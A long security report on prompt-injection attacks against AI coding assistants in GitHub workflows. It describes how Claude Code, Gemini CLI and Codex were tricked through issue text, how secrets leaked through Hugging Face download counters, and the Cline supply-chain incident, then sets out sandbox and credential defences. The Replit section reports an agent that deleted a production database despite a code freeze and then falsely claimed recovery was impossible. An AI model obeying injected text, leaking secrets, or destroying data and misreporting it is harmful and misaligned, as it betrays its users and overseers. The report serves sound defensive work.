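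Default settings can give the assistant more access than its job requires. According to GMO Flatt Security, a workflow that runs Claude Code uses the token of Anthropic's GitHub app unless the project specifies another. This simplifies setup, but the app has broad permissions, and the assistant receives them even if the project only wants it to flag duplicate issues.

### Novee's tests on the vendors' own repositories

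Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee, tested each assistant on its vendor's own repository in the default configuration, so the vendors couldn't blame a customer's settings. He presented the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference:

| Assistant | What the outsider had to do | What the attack could reach | Vendor's severity score | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Open an issue that mentioned `@claude` | GitHub token, Anthropic API key and other workflow secrets | 6.0 out of 10, for the last of three flaws | Several patches, ending with version 2.1.163 |
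| Gemini CLI | Open an issue | GitHub token, Gemini key and write access to the code | 10.0, for two flaws together | Version 0.39.1 |
| Codex | Open an issue | The instructions for a second run that held a GitHub token | None reported | OpenAI changed its own workflow |

Novee sells automated security testing, but others have found similar problems. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that Claude Code's GitHub Action could expose workflow secrets when it processed untrusted issues. The security firm Aikido had earlier described the general pattern, in which a workflow inserts a stranger's text into an assistant's prompt. Aikido also found this pattern in real projects.

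### Claude Code: three attacks and three fixes

Anthropic had approved some tool calls in advance, including file edits and a few git commands. According to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes on the talk, each command also had to pass 23 checks, which looked mainly for punctuation that can hide a second command inside a permitted one. Meged used no such punctuation, but instead used an option of a permitted git command that names a program for git to start. The command passed the checks, git started the program, and the attacker could run commands on the runner and collect its secrets.

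Anthropic then removed most shell access, but Claude Code still ran more than 40 "read-only" commands without approval. A second, shorter list confined some of these commands to the project folder but omitted one that prints files. The model could therefore read any file on the runner, including one that exposed the secrets in environment variables.

Anthropic replied that the folder restriction was never meant as a security barrier, but said it would be interested in a way to get data out. Meged found one in a reporting feature that copied every tool result into the workflow's summary page. Anthropic closed that route as well, and he moved on to Hugging Face.

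In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged says Anthropic's fixes weren't lazy and that each one closed the hole he had reported. He objects to paying a bounty for each bypass because it suggests the vendor has fixed the problem when it has closed only one route. The second round supports him, because Anthropic blocked one way of sending the secrets out but left the model able to read them, so the third attack only needed another way to send them.

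### Why permitting Hugging Face opened a way out

Claude Code's web tool asks for approval before it opens an unfamiliar site. It skipped that step for about 98 hosts, mostly documentation sites, cloud providers and package registries, so that the assistant could look things up on its own. One of these hosts was Hugging Face, where anyone can create an account and publish AI models.

Meged couldn't use the web tool to upload a secret to Hugging Face, and the tool didn't follow redirects to other sites. But Hugging Face shows each model's download count, and it counts a request for a model's configuration file as a download. So he created 64 repositories, one for each character a secret might contain. The injected instructions made the assistant spell out the secret one request at a time, much as in Ayush Paul's attack on Claude's chat product. Each request raised the download count of the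 repository for that character.

A 40-character token would need 40 requests. The counters show total visits but not their order, so an attacker would presumably have to check them after each character or create separate repositories for each position. This is slow, but a stolen API key may stay valid for months.

A list of approved domains can limit data theft, as discussed for Gordon, but only if the attacker can't observe what happens on those domains. Hugging Face received ordinary requests for public files, never the secret in readable form, and published a count of those requests. Before approving a site for automatic access, a vendor therefore needs to consider what a visit changes on the site as well as what a visitor can post. View and download counts could both carry data, and many sites that host public accounts display one or the other.

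According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), Claude Code had approved a whole hostname, including repositories that attackers controlled. Approving only pages that the site's owner writes would be safer. An assistant that sorts issues may not need web access at all.

Severity scores for this flaw vary widely. Anthropic rated it 6.0 on CVSS version 4, and NVD rated it 9.1 on version 3.1. Thai Red Cross' *Claude Code และ Gemini CLI มีช่องโหว่ที่ทำให้ GitHub Issue สามารถเข้าถึงความลับของ CI Workflow ได้* (2026), a security bulletin, warns against comparing these two scores directly. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) also uses version 3.1 but gives a draft score of 5.3. Red Hat assumed that the attack is complex and requires user interaction. The assumption about user interaction suits a laptop better than a build runner, where the attacker's own issue can start the assistant. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316*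 (2026) listed no known exploitation as of 23 June.

### Gemini CLI: an ignored list and secrets one process away

Google's GitHub Action runs Gemini CLI in auto-approve mode, so the project has to limit the assistant by listing permitted commands. Google's issue-sorting workflow permitted `echo`, which prints text, and a command that displays an issue. Google also removed the GitHub token and the Gemini key from the environment where the model's commands ran.

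Neither precaution worked. In auto-approve mode, Gemini CLI ignored the details of the list, so permission to run `echo` allowed any shell command. The secrets were also still in the environment of the parent process, the program that had started the command. Because the two processes weren't isolated, a single command could read them there.

An attacker could have used the stolen token to change the code in a repository with more than 100,000 stars, and perhaps to reach everyone who installed the next version. Meged demonstrated a way to get that access but didn't publish a malicious release.

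Google's score of 10.0 covers both the ignored command list and a second flaw, according to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a copy of Google's advisory from 24 April. In automated runs, Gemini CLI trusted the project folder and loaded its settings without asking, so a malicious pull request could run code. The advisory credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. It doesn't list a CVE number, but Corgea's *Gemini CLI* links it to CVE-2026-12537.

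Version 0.39.1 enforces the command list and requires explicit trust in the folder. Workflows that specify an older version don't get the fix until someone updates them. Google warned that the change could break existing workflows and told owners to restore trust by setting a variable. Owners whose workflows read untrusted input are supposed to follow Google's hardening advice first, but an owner in a hurry could easily set the variable and skip the advice.

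Neither listed fix moves the secrets out of the parent process. Enforcing the list of permitted commands stops Meged's command, but a project that permits a general file-reading command may still expose the secrets.

### Codex: instructions left for the next run

OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues ran Codex twice in the same job, with an ordinary program between the two runs:

1. The first run read the issue and classified it.
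2. The program checked that the classification was valid.
3. The second run used a GitHub token to apply the result.

The run that read the stranger's text had no token, but it used the same project folder as the second run, which did. Codex loads `AGENTS.md` from that folder as instructions each time it starts. In Meged's attack, the issue led the first run to write an `AGENTS.md` containing the attacker's instructions and then return an ordinary classification. The program approved the classification, and the second run started with those instructions and the token.

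According to the attendee's notes, OpenAI had given the first run no tools, but the run could evidently still write to the folder. The program checked only the answer the run was supposed to produce, not anything else it left behind.

Adversa AI's *Top AI coding agent security resources* (2026) reports that all three vendors' cases ended in remote code execution. That seems too strong for Codex. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, describes the Codex result as control over the instructions for later stages. The damage depends on the second run's tools and token.

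OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the project, made the sandbox read-only and protected `AGENTS.md`. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that vendors have patched all the flaws. But the Thai Red Cross bulletin notes that there is no new Codex version to install for this flaw. A project that copied the two-run design has to change its own workflow.

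Nobody has published a good estimate of how many projects an attacker could exploit. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* gives Novee's figure of more than 100 public repositories with similar configurations, but doesn't explain how Novee counted them. Novee may have searched public workflow files for known settings. Such a search would miss private repositories and include some projects that an attacker couldn't exploit, for example because their tokens have very limited permissions.

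### Cline: a tampered release reached real users

Cline's February 2026 incident shows what can follow when a project leaves such a workflow open. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, gives the project's own account:

1. On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow in which Claude Code analysed new issues. Any GitHub user could trigger it, and the model could run shell commands.
2. An attacker could put instructions in an issue's title and run commands on the runner. The token there could read the code and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code.
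3. The workflow shared a cache with Cline's nightly release. (A cache stores files between runs to save time.) The attacker could push out the genuine files and plant altered ones.
4. The nightly release would then load the altered files and run the attacker's code, with Cline's publishing tokens within reach.
5. Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January. Cline didn't act until he published it on 9 February, when it removed the workflows within 30 minutes. It then tried to replace its tokens but deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one still worked.
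6. On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Installing it also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that the users hadn't asked for.

Rizwan reports the first step and the last two as events, but describes steps 2 to 4 only as things an attacker could do. He doesn't identify a malicious issue or explain how the publisher of version 2.3.0 got the token. Khan found signs of compromise in the nightly workflows, so this route is likely, though the account doesn't prove it.

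The tampered version was the current release for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* repeats StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads, some of which may have come from automated systems. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

These users got unwanted software, but Cline found no stolen data and no other change to the program. Its editor extensions were unaffected. Rizwan calls OpenClaw legitimate and says it poses no security risk, but this somewhat understates the risk of an agent installed without the user's knowledge. Whoever had the token could have published something much worse, such as the malware that Nx users received.

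Read-only access to the code didn't protect Cline, because the model could run commands and the runner shared a cache with a more privileged workflow. Rizwan describes such a setup as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Two ordinary failures also mattered. Cline left a correct report unanswered for more than five weeks, and it checked its token replacement on a management page that didn't show the exposed token.

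Cline has since removed its AI issue-sorting workflows and stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It also no longer stores long-lived npm tokens, which could be stolen, because GitHub now confirms the identity of each publishing run. When Cline replaces a credential, it now tests whether the old one has stopped working.

Pillar Security describes a 2026 campaign in which another attacker probed projects belonging to Microsoft, DataDog and others for weak workflows. In a repository where Claude Code reviewed pull requests, the attacker replaced the assistant's configuration file with hostile instructions. Pillar thinks an AI agent probably ran the campaign, partly because probes came 59 seconds apart, but an ordinary script could do the same.

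### One workflow before and after

Suppose a project wants a label on every new issue. The first version below gives the whole task to the assistant, and the second splits it between two jobs:

| | One job | Two jobs |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Run commands, edit files, fetch pages and apply labels | Read the issue and return one word |
| Token in the model's job | Can write to code and issues | Can only read |
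| Who applies the label | The model | A short script in a separate job, without a model |
| Token in the labelling job | Same as above | Can write to issues, not code |
| Permitted labels | Any | `bug`, `question`, `feature`, `documentation` |
| Shared folder or cache | Yes | No |

An attacker files an issue called "Crash at startup" that contains hidden instructions to change the project's code. In the first version, a model that follows them has the tools and the token to make the change. In the second, the model can only return a word. If it returns anything except one of the four labels, the script discards the answer and leaves the issue for a person.

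The script should also take the issue's number from GitHub, not from the model. Otherwise, the attacker could relabel somebody else's issue. It must compare the model's answer with the list as plain text and must not paste it into a shell command, the mistake that let an attacker into Nx.

The first job still needs a key to pay for the model. The project should use a separate key with a spending limit, and give the model no tool that could read it. Otherwise even the labels could leak the key. Four labels can form 64 sequences of three, so the labels on three issues could encode one character of the key, much as Hugging Face's counters did.

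### What an attacker can still do

The attacker can still make the model choose the wrong label from the permitted set. The model could label a report of a serious security flaw as a `question`, which nobody might read for a week, or give a trivial complaint a label that puts it ahead of more urgent issues. People who rely on the labels should occasionally check them. The attacker can also file many issues to use up the model's budget.

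A wrong label is more serious if it triggers another action. Adversa AI summarises a case in which Google's repository for its agent-building toolkit, ADK, had one assistant that anyone could reach and another, with write access to issues and pull requests, that only maintainers were supposed to start. Separating their jobs didn't help, because text in a pull request led the first assistant to post a comment that started the second.

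GitHub guards against some of this by not starting most workflows in response to changes made with a job's built-in token. Changes made with an app's token or a personal token can still start them. In the two-job example, the project should therefore use the built-in token for labelling and make sure that none of the four labels triggers a release, a build or another assistant.

Code review is harder to split this way, because a useful review can't be one word from a list. A separate job can post the assistant's comments without giving the model a write token, but it can't verify that they are accurate. As with GitLab Duo, hidden text could still lead the assistant to praise a malicious change, so a person has to read the code before accepting it.

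## Limiting what an assistant can reach: isolation, credentials and network rules

In the two-job workflow for labelling issues, an attacker who deceives the model gains little more than a wrong label, because the model has no tool or token for anything else. Developers can do something similar on their own machines by restricting the files, credentials and network addresses an assistant can reach. Software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement has to enforce these restrictions. They also protect against an assistant's own mistakes. In July 2025, a customer of the coding platform Replit lost a database to such a mistake.

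### Replit: a deleted database and no attacker

Replit is a website where people build and publish apps, largely by describing them to an assistant called Agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app this way. According to SaaStr, Agent then deleted the app's production (live) database, which contained 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) gives similar figures.

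Lemkin had declared a code freeze, with eleven warnings in capital letters, but it existed only as text in the conversation, and Agent could still change the database. The app also used a single database for testing and live data, so a command run during development destroyed the real records.

Agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Press reports also quote Agent's statement that it had "panicked". That statement is weak evidence of what caused the deletion because it is generated text, like the false claim about recovery.

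The lasting damage was probably smaller than the headlines suggested. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* describes the project as a demo app containing real data and says Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. SaaStr gives a similar figure, but for the time spent building the app, and reports that the recovery succeeded.

On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and production, easier recovery, and a planning mode in which Agent can't change anything. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit then separated the databases for all new apps.

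As of November 2026, Replit doesn't let Agent modify the production database. Agent can read the live data only through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure take effect when the user publishes the app, after Replit has flagged any that could remove data and the user has approved them.

Of these changes, the separation matters most, because it would have prevented the deletion even if Agent had ignored every instruction. However, Agent can still read customers' records, so hidden instructions could lead to a leak. The separation also protects only the database that Replit manages. If the developer has saved a password for another database in the app's secrets, Agent may be able to do whatever that password allows.

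### What three sandboxes restrict

A sandbox checks which file or address a program tries to reach, whatever the reason. It also covers any programs that the first one starts. In Hall and Engelbrecht's project, an innocent-looking setup script gave an attacker control of a shell. In a sandbox with a restricted network, the script's connection to the attacker would probably have failed even if the developer had approved the script.

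Docker Sandboxes, described in Docker's *Isolation layers*, runs the whole agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. Claude Code and Codex instead use features of the developer's own operating system to confine the commands that the model runs. The defaults below come from Docker's and Anthropic's documentation from autumn 2026 and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of May 2026:

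| | Docker Sandboxes | Claude Code | Codex on the developer's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default? | The developer has to start the agent in one | No | Yes |
| What it confines | The whole agent | Shell commands | Commands the model generates |
| Files it can read | The shared project | Nearly the whole machine | No default limit described |
| Files it can change | The shared project | The project and a temporary folder, except protected files | The project and temporary folders, except protected files |
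| Network | Destinations that a policy allows | Domains the user approves | None |

Suppose an assistant follows instructions in a README to run a command that reads `~/.aws/credentials` and sends the contents to an attacker's server. In Docker's sandbox, the file isn't there, because the developer shared only the project folder. In Codex, the command can probably read the file but has no network connection, so Codex has to ask the developer before the contents can be sent.

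In Claude Code with the sandbox on, the command can also read the file. The connection then waits for a decision because the stranger's domain isn't on the approved list. If the developer has turned on auto-approve mode, Claude Code allows the connection unless somebody has locked the list. A developer who relies on the sandbox instead of prompts could therefore still have the key stolen.

Claude Code's sandbox also does not cover its file-reading and web tools, which follow separate permission rules, or local MCP servers, which run with the developer's full access. A sandbox rule can therefore block a shell command from reading a file that the file tool can still open. This is the reverse of the Antigravity case, where the file tool blocked access to a file that a shell command could read. Anthropic's remedy is to run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its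 separate sandbox program.

By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux package is missing or the machine runs native Windows. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can also propose rerunning it outside. The developer normally has to approve this, but not if an existing rule already allows the command. One setting makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox is unavailable, and another disables retries outside the sandbox.

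### Files that run after the session ends

A sandboxed coding assistant still needs to change project files, and some of those files later run programs outside the sandbox. Docker's list of such files includes build files, editor settings, the assistant's own configuration and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs when a developer commits or pushes code. Hooks are particularly easy to overlook because they don't appear in `git diff`, which developers normally use to review changes.

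Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from changing Git hooks, the project's MCP configuration and the `.vscode` folder, which Marzouk's settings-file attack used. Codex makes `.git` and its own configuration folders read-only, but OpenAI's list of protected folders in May didn't include `.vscode`.

Docker also offers a clone mode, in which the agent works on a private copy of the developer's repository inside the virtual machine. Nothing changes on the developer's machine until the developer fetches the result. But the agent can still read everything in the original folder, including a `.env` file that Git ignores, so clone mode doesn't hide secrets stored there.

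A sandbox cannot protect a developer who takes malicious code out of it and runs it. In the AIShellJack study, assistants without a terminal wrote the malicious pattern into the project's main file in most tests. Docker advises treating files from a sandbox like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. This is the right standard, though reviewing the files uses up some of the time the assistant saved.

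### Containers that protect very little

How well an ordinary container isolates an assistant depends on what developers attach to the container, but many assume that running the assistant in one is enough to isolate it.

A developer may mount their whole home directory in the assistant's container so that the assistant can find its settings and logins. This also puts the developer's SSH and cloud keys inside the container, which usually has open network access. If the directory is writable, a deceived assistant can also add a command to `~/.zshrc`, and that command will run outside the container the next time the developer opens a terminal.

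Attaching the Docker socket is at least as risky. The socket is the file through which programs send commands to the Docker daemon, and developers share it so that an assistant can build images. The daemon runs outside the container, so a deceived assistant can use it to start a second container with the machine's disk attached. Docker says sharing the socket would give the agent "full access to your environment". On Mac and Windows, Docker Desktop's virtual machine gives only limited protection, because the folders developers share with it often include the home directory.

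Docker Sandboxes avoids the problem by giving each virtual machine its own Docker daemon. But a local MCP server connected through Docker's gateway runs on the developer's machine and uses that machine's daemon.

Docker commands don't work in Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic suggests exempting the ones a project needs, but an exempted command runs with the developer's full access. For example, `docker compose` starts containers from a project file that the model can edit. If developers exempt it and let it run without an approval prompt, they lose much of the sandbox's protection.

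Even a container with nothing extra attached holds whatever the assistant needs to work. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs without its own sandbox in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything inside the container, including the Codex login. OpenAI recommends this setup only for trusted projects.

### Credentials that are worth less to a thief

A credential is safest where the assistant can't reach it. If a task requires one, the developer can limit what it permits (its scope) and how long it stays valid.

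Suppose a developer asks an assistant why uploads to a cloud storage folder keep failing. If the assistant has an administrator's key that never expires, anyone who steals it could delete every resource in the account until somebody notices. A key that can only read that folder and expires in an hour would limit the thief to copying the folder's contents during that hour. However, the developer has to request a new key for each session, and the assistant can't investigate a fault outside the folder.

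Limiting a key's scope usually matters more than setting an expiry date, since malware can use a stolen key within seconds. Expiry helps when the theft is slow, as with the Hugging Face download counters, or when stolen keys stay in circulation. Many of the secrets from the Nx attack still worked when Wiz examined them.

An assistant can sometimes use a credential without having it. In Docker's sandbox, this works as follows:

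1. The agent sends a request to its AI provider without the real API key.
2. A proxy, a program on the developer's machine that relays the sandbox's traffic, intercepts the request.
3. The proxy adds the key and sends the request on.

A writer for DZone searched the sandbox's environment variables and found no key, although the agent was making authenticated requests throughout the session. In guidance for its developers, the University of Cambridge notes that the session token also stays outside the sandbox when a user signs in to Claude from inside it.

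This stops an attacker from copying the key, but a deceived assistant can still use it. Docker's sandbox has the same weakness with SSH, because by default it gives the agent access to the program that signs SSH logins. The private key stays outside the sandbox, but any process inside can use that program to log in to a server the network policy allows. Developers who don't need SSH in the sandbox should turn off this access.

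Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead of a secret and have its proxy substitute the real value in outgoing requests. The developer has to list each secret, because Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files or variables. The developer should also specify which domain may receive each secret. Otherwise the proxy substitutes the real value in requests to every approved domain, and an attacker might be able to read what reaches one of them.

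Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it sets up the project and removes them before the agent starts. The agent can't leak them, but it also can't run tests that need them. A tampered package like those in the Nx attack could still steal the secrets during setup, which installs packages while both the secrets and the network are available.

### Outbound network rules

Docker, Claude Code and Codex can all restrict connections to a list of approved destinations. In Docker's and Claude Code's sandboxes, programs have no direct route to the network and must go through a proxy, which checks each destination. This also blocks the `ping` and `dig` leaks found in Amazon Q, as long as the commands run inside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox blocks `ping`, and Docker's also applies its network policy to name lookups.

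Data can still leak through an approved site if outsiders can post there or observe visits. Anthropic warns against approving a domain as broad as github.com, where an attacker could get the assistant to post a secret in a public project.

A program may also be able to get around the check through domain fronting. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks only the site name that a program gives, not the contents of the encrypted connection. The program can therefore name an approved site openly and a different one inside the encrypted request. If both sites use the same hosting network, that network may deliver the request to the second site. Docker describes a proxy that decrypts the traffic and checks the site name inside, which should make this harder, but the user then has to trust the proxy with everything the sandbox sends.

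Codex handles web searches separately. By default, it searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, so an attacker can't immediately get a new page to the model. OpenAI still treats the results as untrusted. Auto-approve mode removes the approval prompts and also switches Codex to live pages, which adds risk.

Network rules can block ordinary work. In Claude Code's sandbox, most database programs and plain SSH can't connect even to an approved site, because they don't use the sandbox's proxy. Git over SSH also fails on a Mac. The easy fix is to exempt the program, but this removes all of its network limits.

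OpenAI runs Codex internally with a list of expected destinations and a list of blocked ones, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. That seems a reasonable compromise for interactive work. On a build runner, where nobody is available to give approval, the software has to refuse unfamiliar domains.

### Central policy and GitHub's bypass setting

If developers can switch off a control, it will probably be off on some machines, so organisations may prefer to enforce settings centrally. In June 2026, GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced an enterprise-managed setting, `disableBypassPermissionsMode`, that stops Copilot users from turning on auto-approve mode.

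An administrator puts the setting in a file in the company's `.github-private` repository. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), Copilot fetches the file when a user signs in, refreshes it hourly and gives it precedence over the user's own settings files.

The setting covers VS Code, the Copilot app and the command-line program. In July, according to GitHub, it blocked the command-line program's `--yolo` option but not narrower options such as `--allow-all-tools`. By November, GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* listed all of these options as having no effect. If an administrator mistypes the setting's value, the command-line program still blocks auto-approve mode.

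Even with that mode disabled, Copilot can carry out read-only operations and anything the rules allow without approval. Its "assisted" mode also lets commands it classifies as safe run without approval, and administrators have to disable that separately. The bypass setting doesn't apply to Copilot's cloud agent (GitHub, 2026). Where it does apply, it mostly brings back approval prompts, which users often accept without reading.

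Other settings in the same file don't depend on the user's attention:

- Deny rules can block a command or a folder such as `~/.ssh`.
- Sandbox settings can require a sandbox, prevent users from leaving it and stop Copilot from working if it can't start. GitHub treats these as three separate settings, so an administrator needs all of them.
- A list of permitted MCP servers can identify each one by its web address or exact command. GitHub advises against relying on names, because users choose them. An attacker could exploit this too, as with the harmless-sounding server names in TrustFall.

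In VS Code, the deny rules and sandbox settings cover only sessions that use a component called Agent Host, while the bypass setting applies more widely. On Windows, Copilot's rules about which sites a command can reach work only if programs use the proxy, so a malicious program could evade them by not using it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have comparable controls. A company can require Claude Code's sandbox and prevent Claude Code from retrying commands outside it, but developers can still exempt commands in their personal settings. OpenAI's central policy can prevent Codex from running without a sandbox, and OpenAI uses this policy for its own staff.

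Central policy helps less once malware is running on a developer's machine. The Nx malware started victims' assistants with approval prompts turned off. A setting like GitHub's could block that option in Copilot, but malware with the developer's privileges can search the disk without an assistant.

### How far the models' own resistance goes

Anthropic publishes prompt-injection results in its system cards, the technical reports it releases with new models. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a post on a community site, reproduces these figures for coding from the Opus 4.6 card of February 2026:

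| Model, without extra safeguards | Success on one attempt | Success within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.7% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with or without extended thinking | 0.0% | 0.0% |

VentureBeat also reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in what it describes as a constrained coding environment. The same model did much worse when it controlled a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt 78.6% of attacks had succeeded without Anthropic's safeguards and 57.1% with them. Results from one setting therefore may not hold in another. Even within coding, 200 failures in a row would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 1.5% per attempt.

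Newer figures come from a benchmark of general tool use by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the Opus 5 system card, which says attacks on the model succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The 15-attempt rates were 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. These results suggest progress, but Anthropic published them about its own product, and they don't measure coding.

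Independent tests on coding tasks have found higher rates. *Beyond the Payload*, for example, reports higher rates for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. This doesn't contradict the system cards' figures for Opus, because Sonnet is a smaller model, but many developers use it.

Even a low rate adds up over repeated attempts. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and that the attempts are independent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* gives 1% as the rate Anthropic measured against an attacker who adapts, and describes it as a meaningful risk. Each attempt fails with probability 0.99, so the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366. The chance of at least one success is then:

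1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.634, or about 63%

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after 69 attempts. At 0.1% per attempt, 100 attempts give a chance of just under 10%, and an even chance takes about 693 attempts. Reducing the success rate tenfold therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which may take little extra effort if they are automated.

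Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one attack is likely to resist similar ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in Gray Swan's tests succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt. If attempts were independent, this would imply 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100 (the match with the earlier 63% is a coincidence). Assuming independence can therefore greatly overstate the risk from a persistent attack on one target.

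It is less misleading when an attacker publishes one poisoned package that 100 developers' assistants read. If the attack has a 1% chance of succeeding against each assistant, it will claim one victim on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

### Designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions

Some researchers try to make a successful injection harmless by changing how the assistant works. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL divides the work between two models:

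1. One model sees the user's request but no outside content. It writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and in what order.
2. A separate model, which can't call tools, reads the outside content and extracts the values the program needs, such as a date or an address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It tracks where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call.

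If a user asks CaMeL to send a document to the address in some meeting notes, hidden text in the notes can't add a step that deletes files, because CaMeL writes the program that sets the steps before it reads the notes. The hidden text could still supply an attacker's address, but CaMeL tracks that the address came from the notes and can block sending a private document there.

On AgentDojo, a set of office, travel and banking tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. That reduction is moderate, but it could be larger for coding. When a developer asks why a build failed, the next step depends on an untrusted log, and a program written before the log is read can't include every possible repair. CaMeL also doesn't prevent outside text from causing a false answer, such as a review that praises malicious code.

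Microsoft's FIDES is based on a similar idea, information-flow control, in which software tracks where data came from and limits how the assistant can use it. Bouras and colleagues built a simpler harness, closer to everyday coding, that fixes the permitted files and commands in advance. It had little effect on completed repairs in their small test.

### What a single developer can do

These measures are in rough order of value:

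1. Remove production passwords and permanent cloud keys from the machine, and use narrow, expiring ones when a task needs them. This means signing in more often, and some tests won't run.
2. Run the assistant in a sandbox that doesn't include the home directory or the Docker socket. For an unfamiliar project, use a virtual machine and a private copy of the code. Setup takes time, and the assistant can no longer inspect the developer's real containers.
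3. Allow connections only to the few sites the project needs. Package installations and documentation searches will sometimes fail until the developer adds another site.
4. Before committing or reopening the project, check Git hooks, build files and editor settings for changes. This takes a few minutes per session and requires some knowledge of what those files do.
5. Keep backups that the assistant can't change, and practise restoring them. This takes storage and an occasional afternoon, but it also covers accidents like the one at Replit.

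### What an organisation can do

An organisation can also change the systems that developers connect to:

1. Separate production from development, and give assistants no write access to production. This requires a second environment, and urgent repairs will take longer.
2. Issue credentials for one task at a time, with automatic expiry. Somebody has to build and run the service that issues them, and work stops if it fails.
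3. Require a sandbox centrally, disable auto-approve mode outside it, and make the assistant refuse to start if the sandbox is unavailable. Some tools will break, and Claude Code users on native Windows will have to move to a Linux environment or a container.
4. Maintain lists of approved sites, MCP servers and plugins. Developers will have to wait for additions, and if the wait is long, some will look for a way around the lists.
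5. Record tool calls so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. GitHub warns that recorded content can include source code and paths to files that hold secrets, so the logs need protection too.
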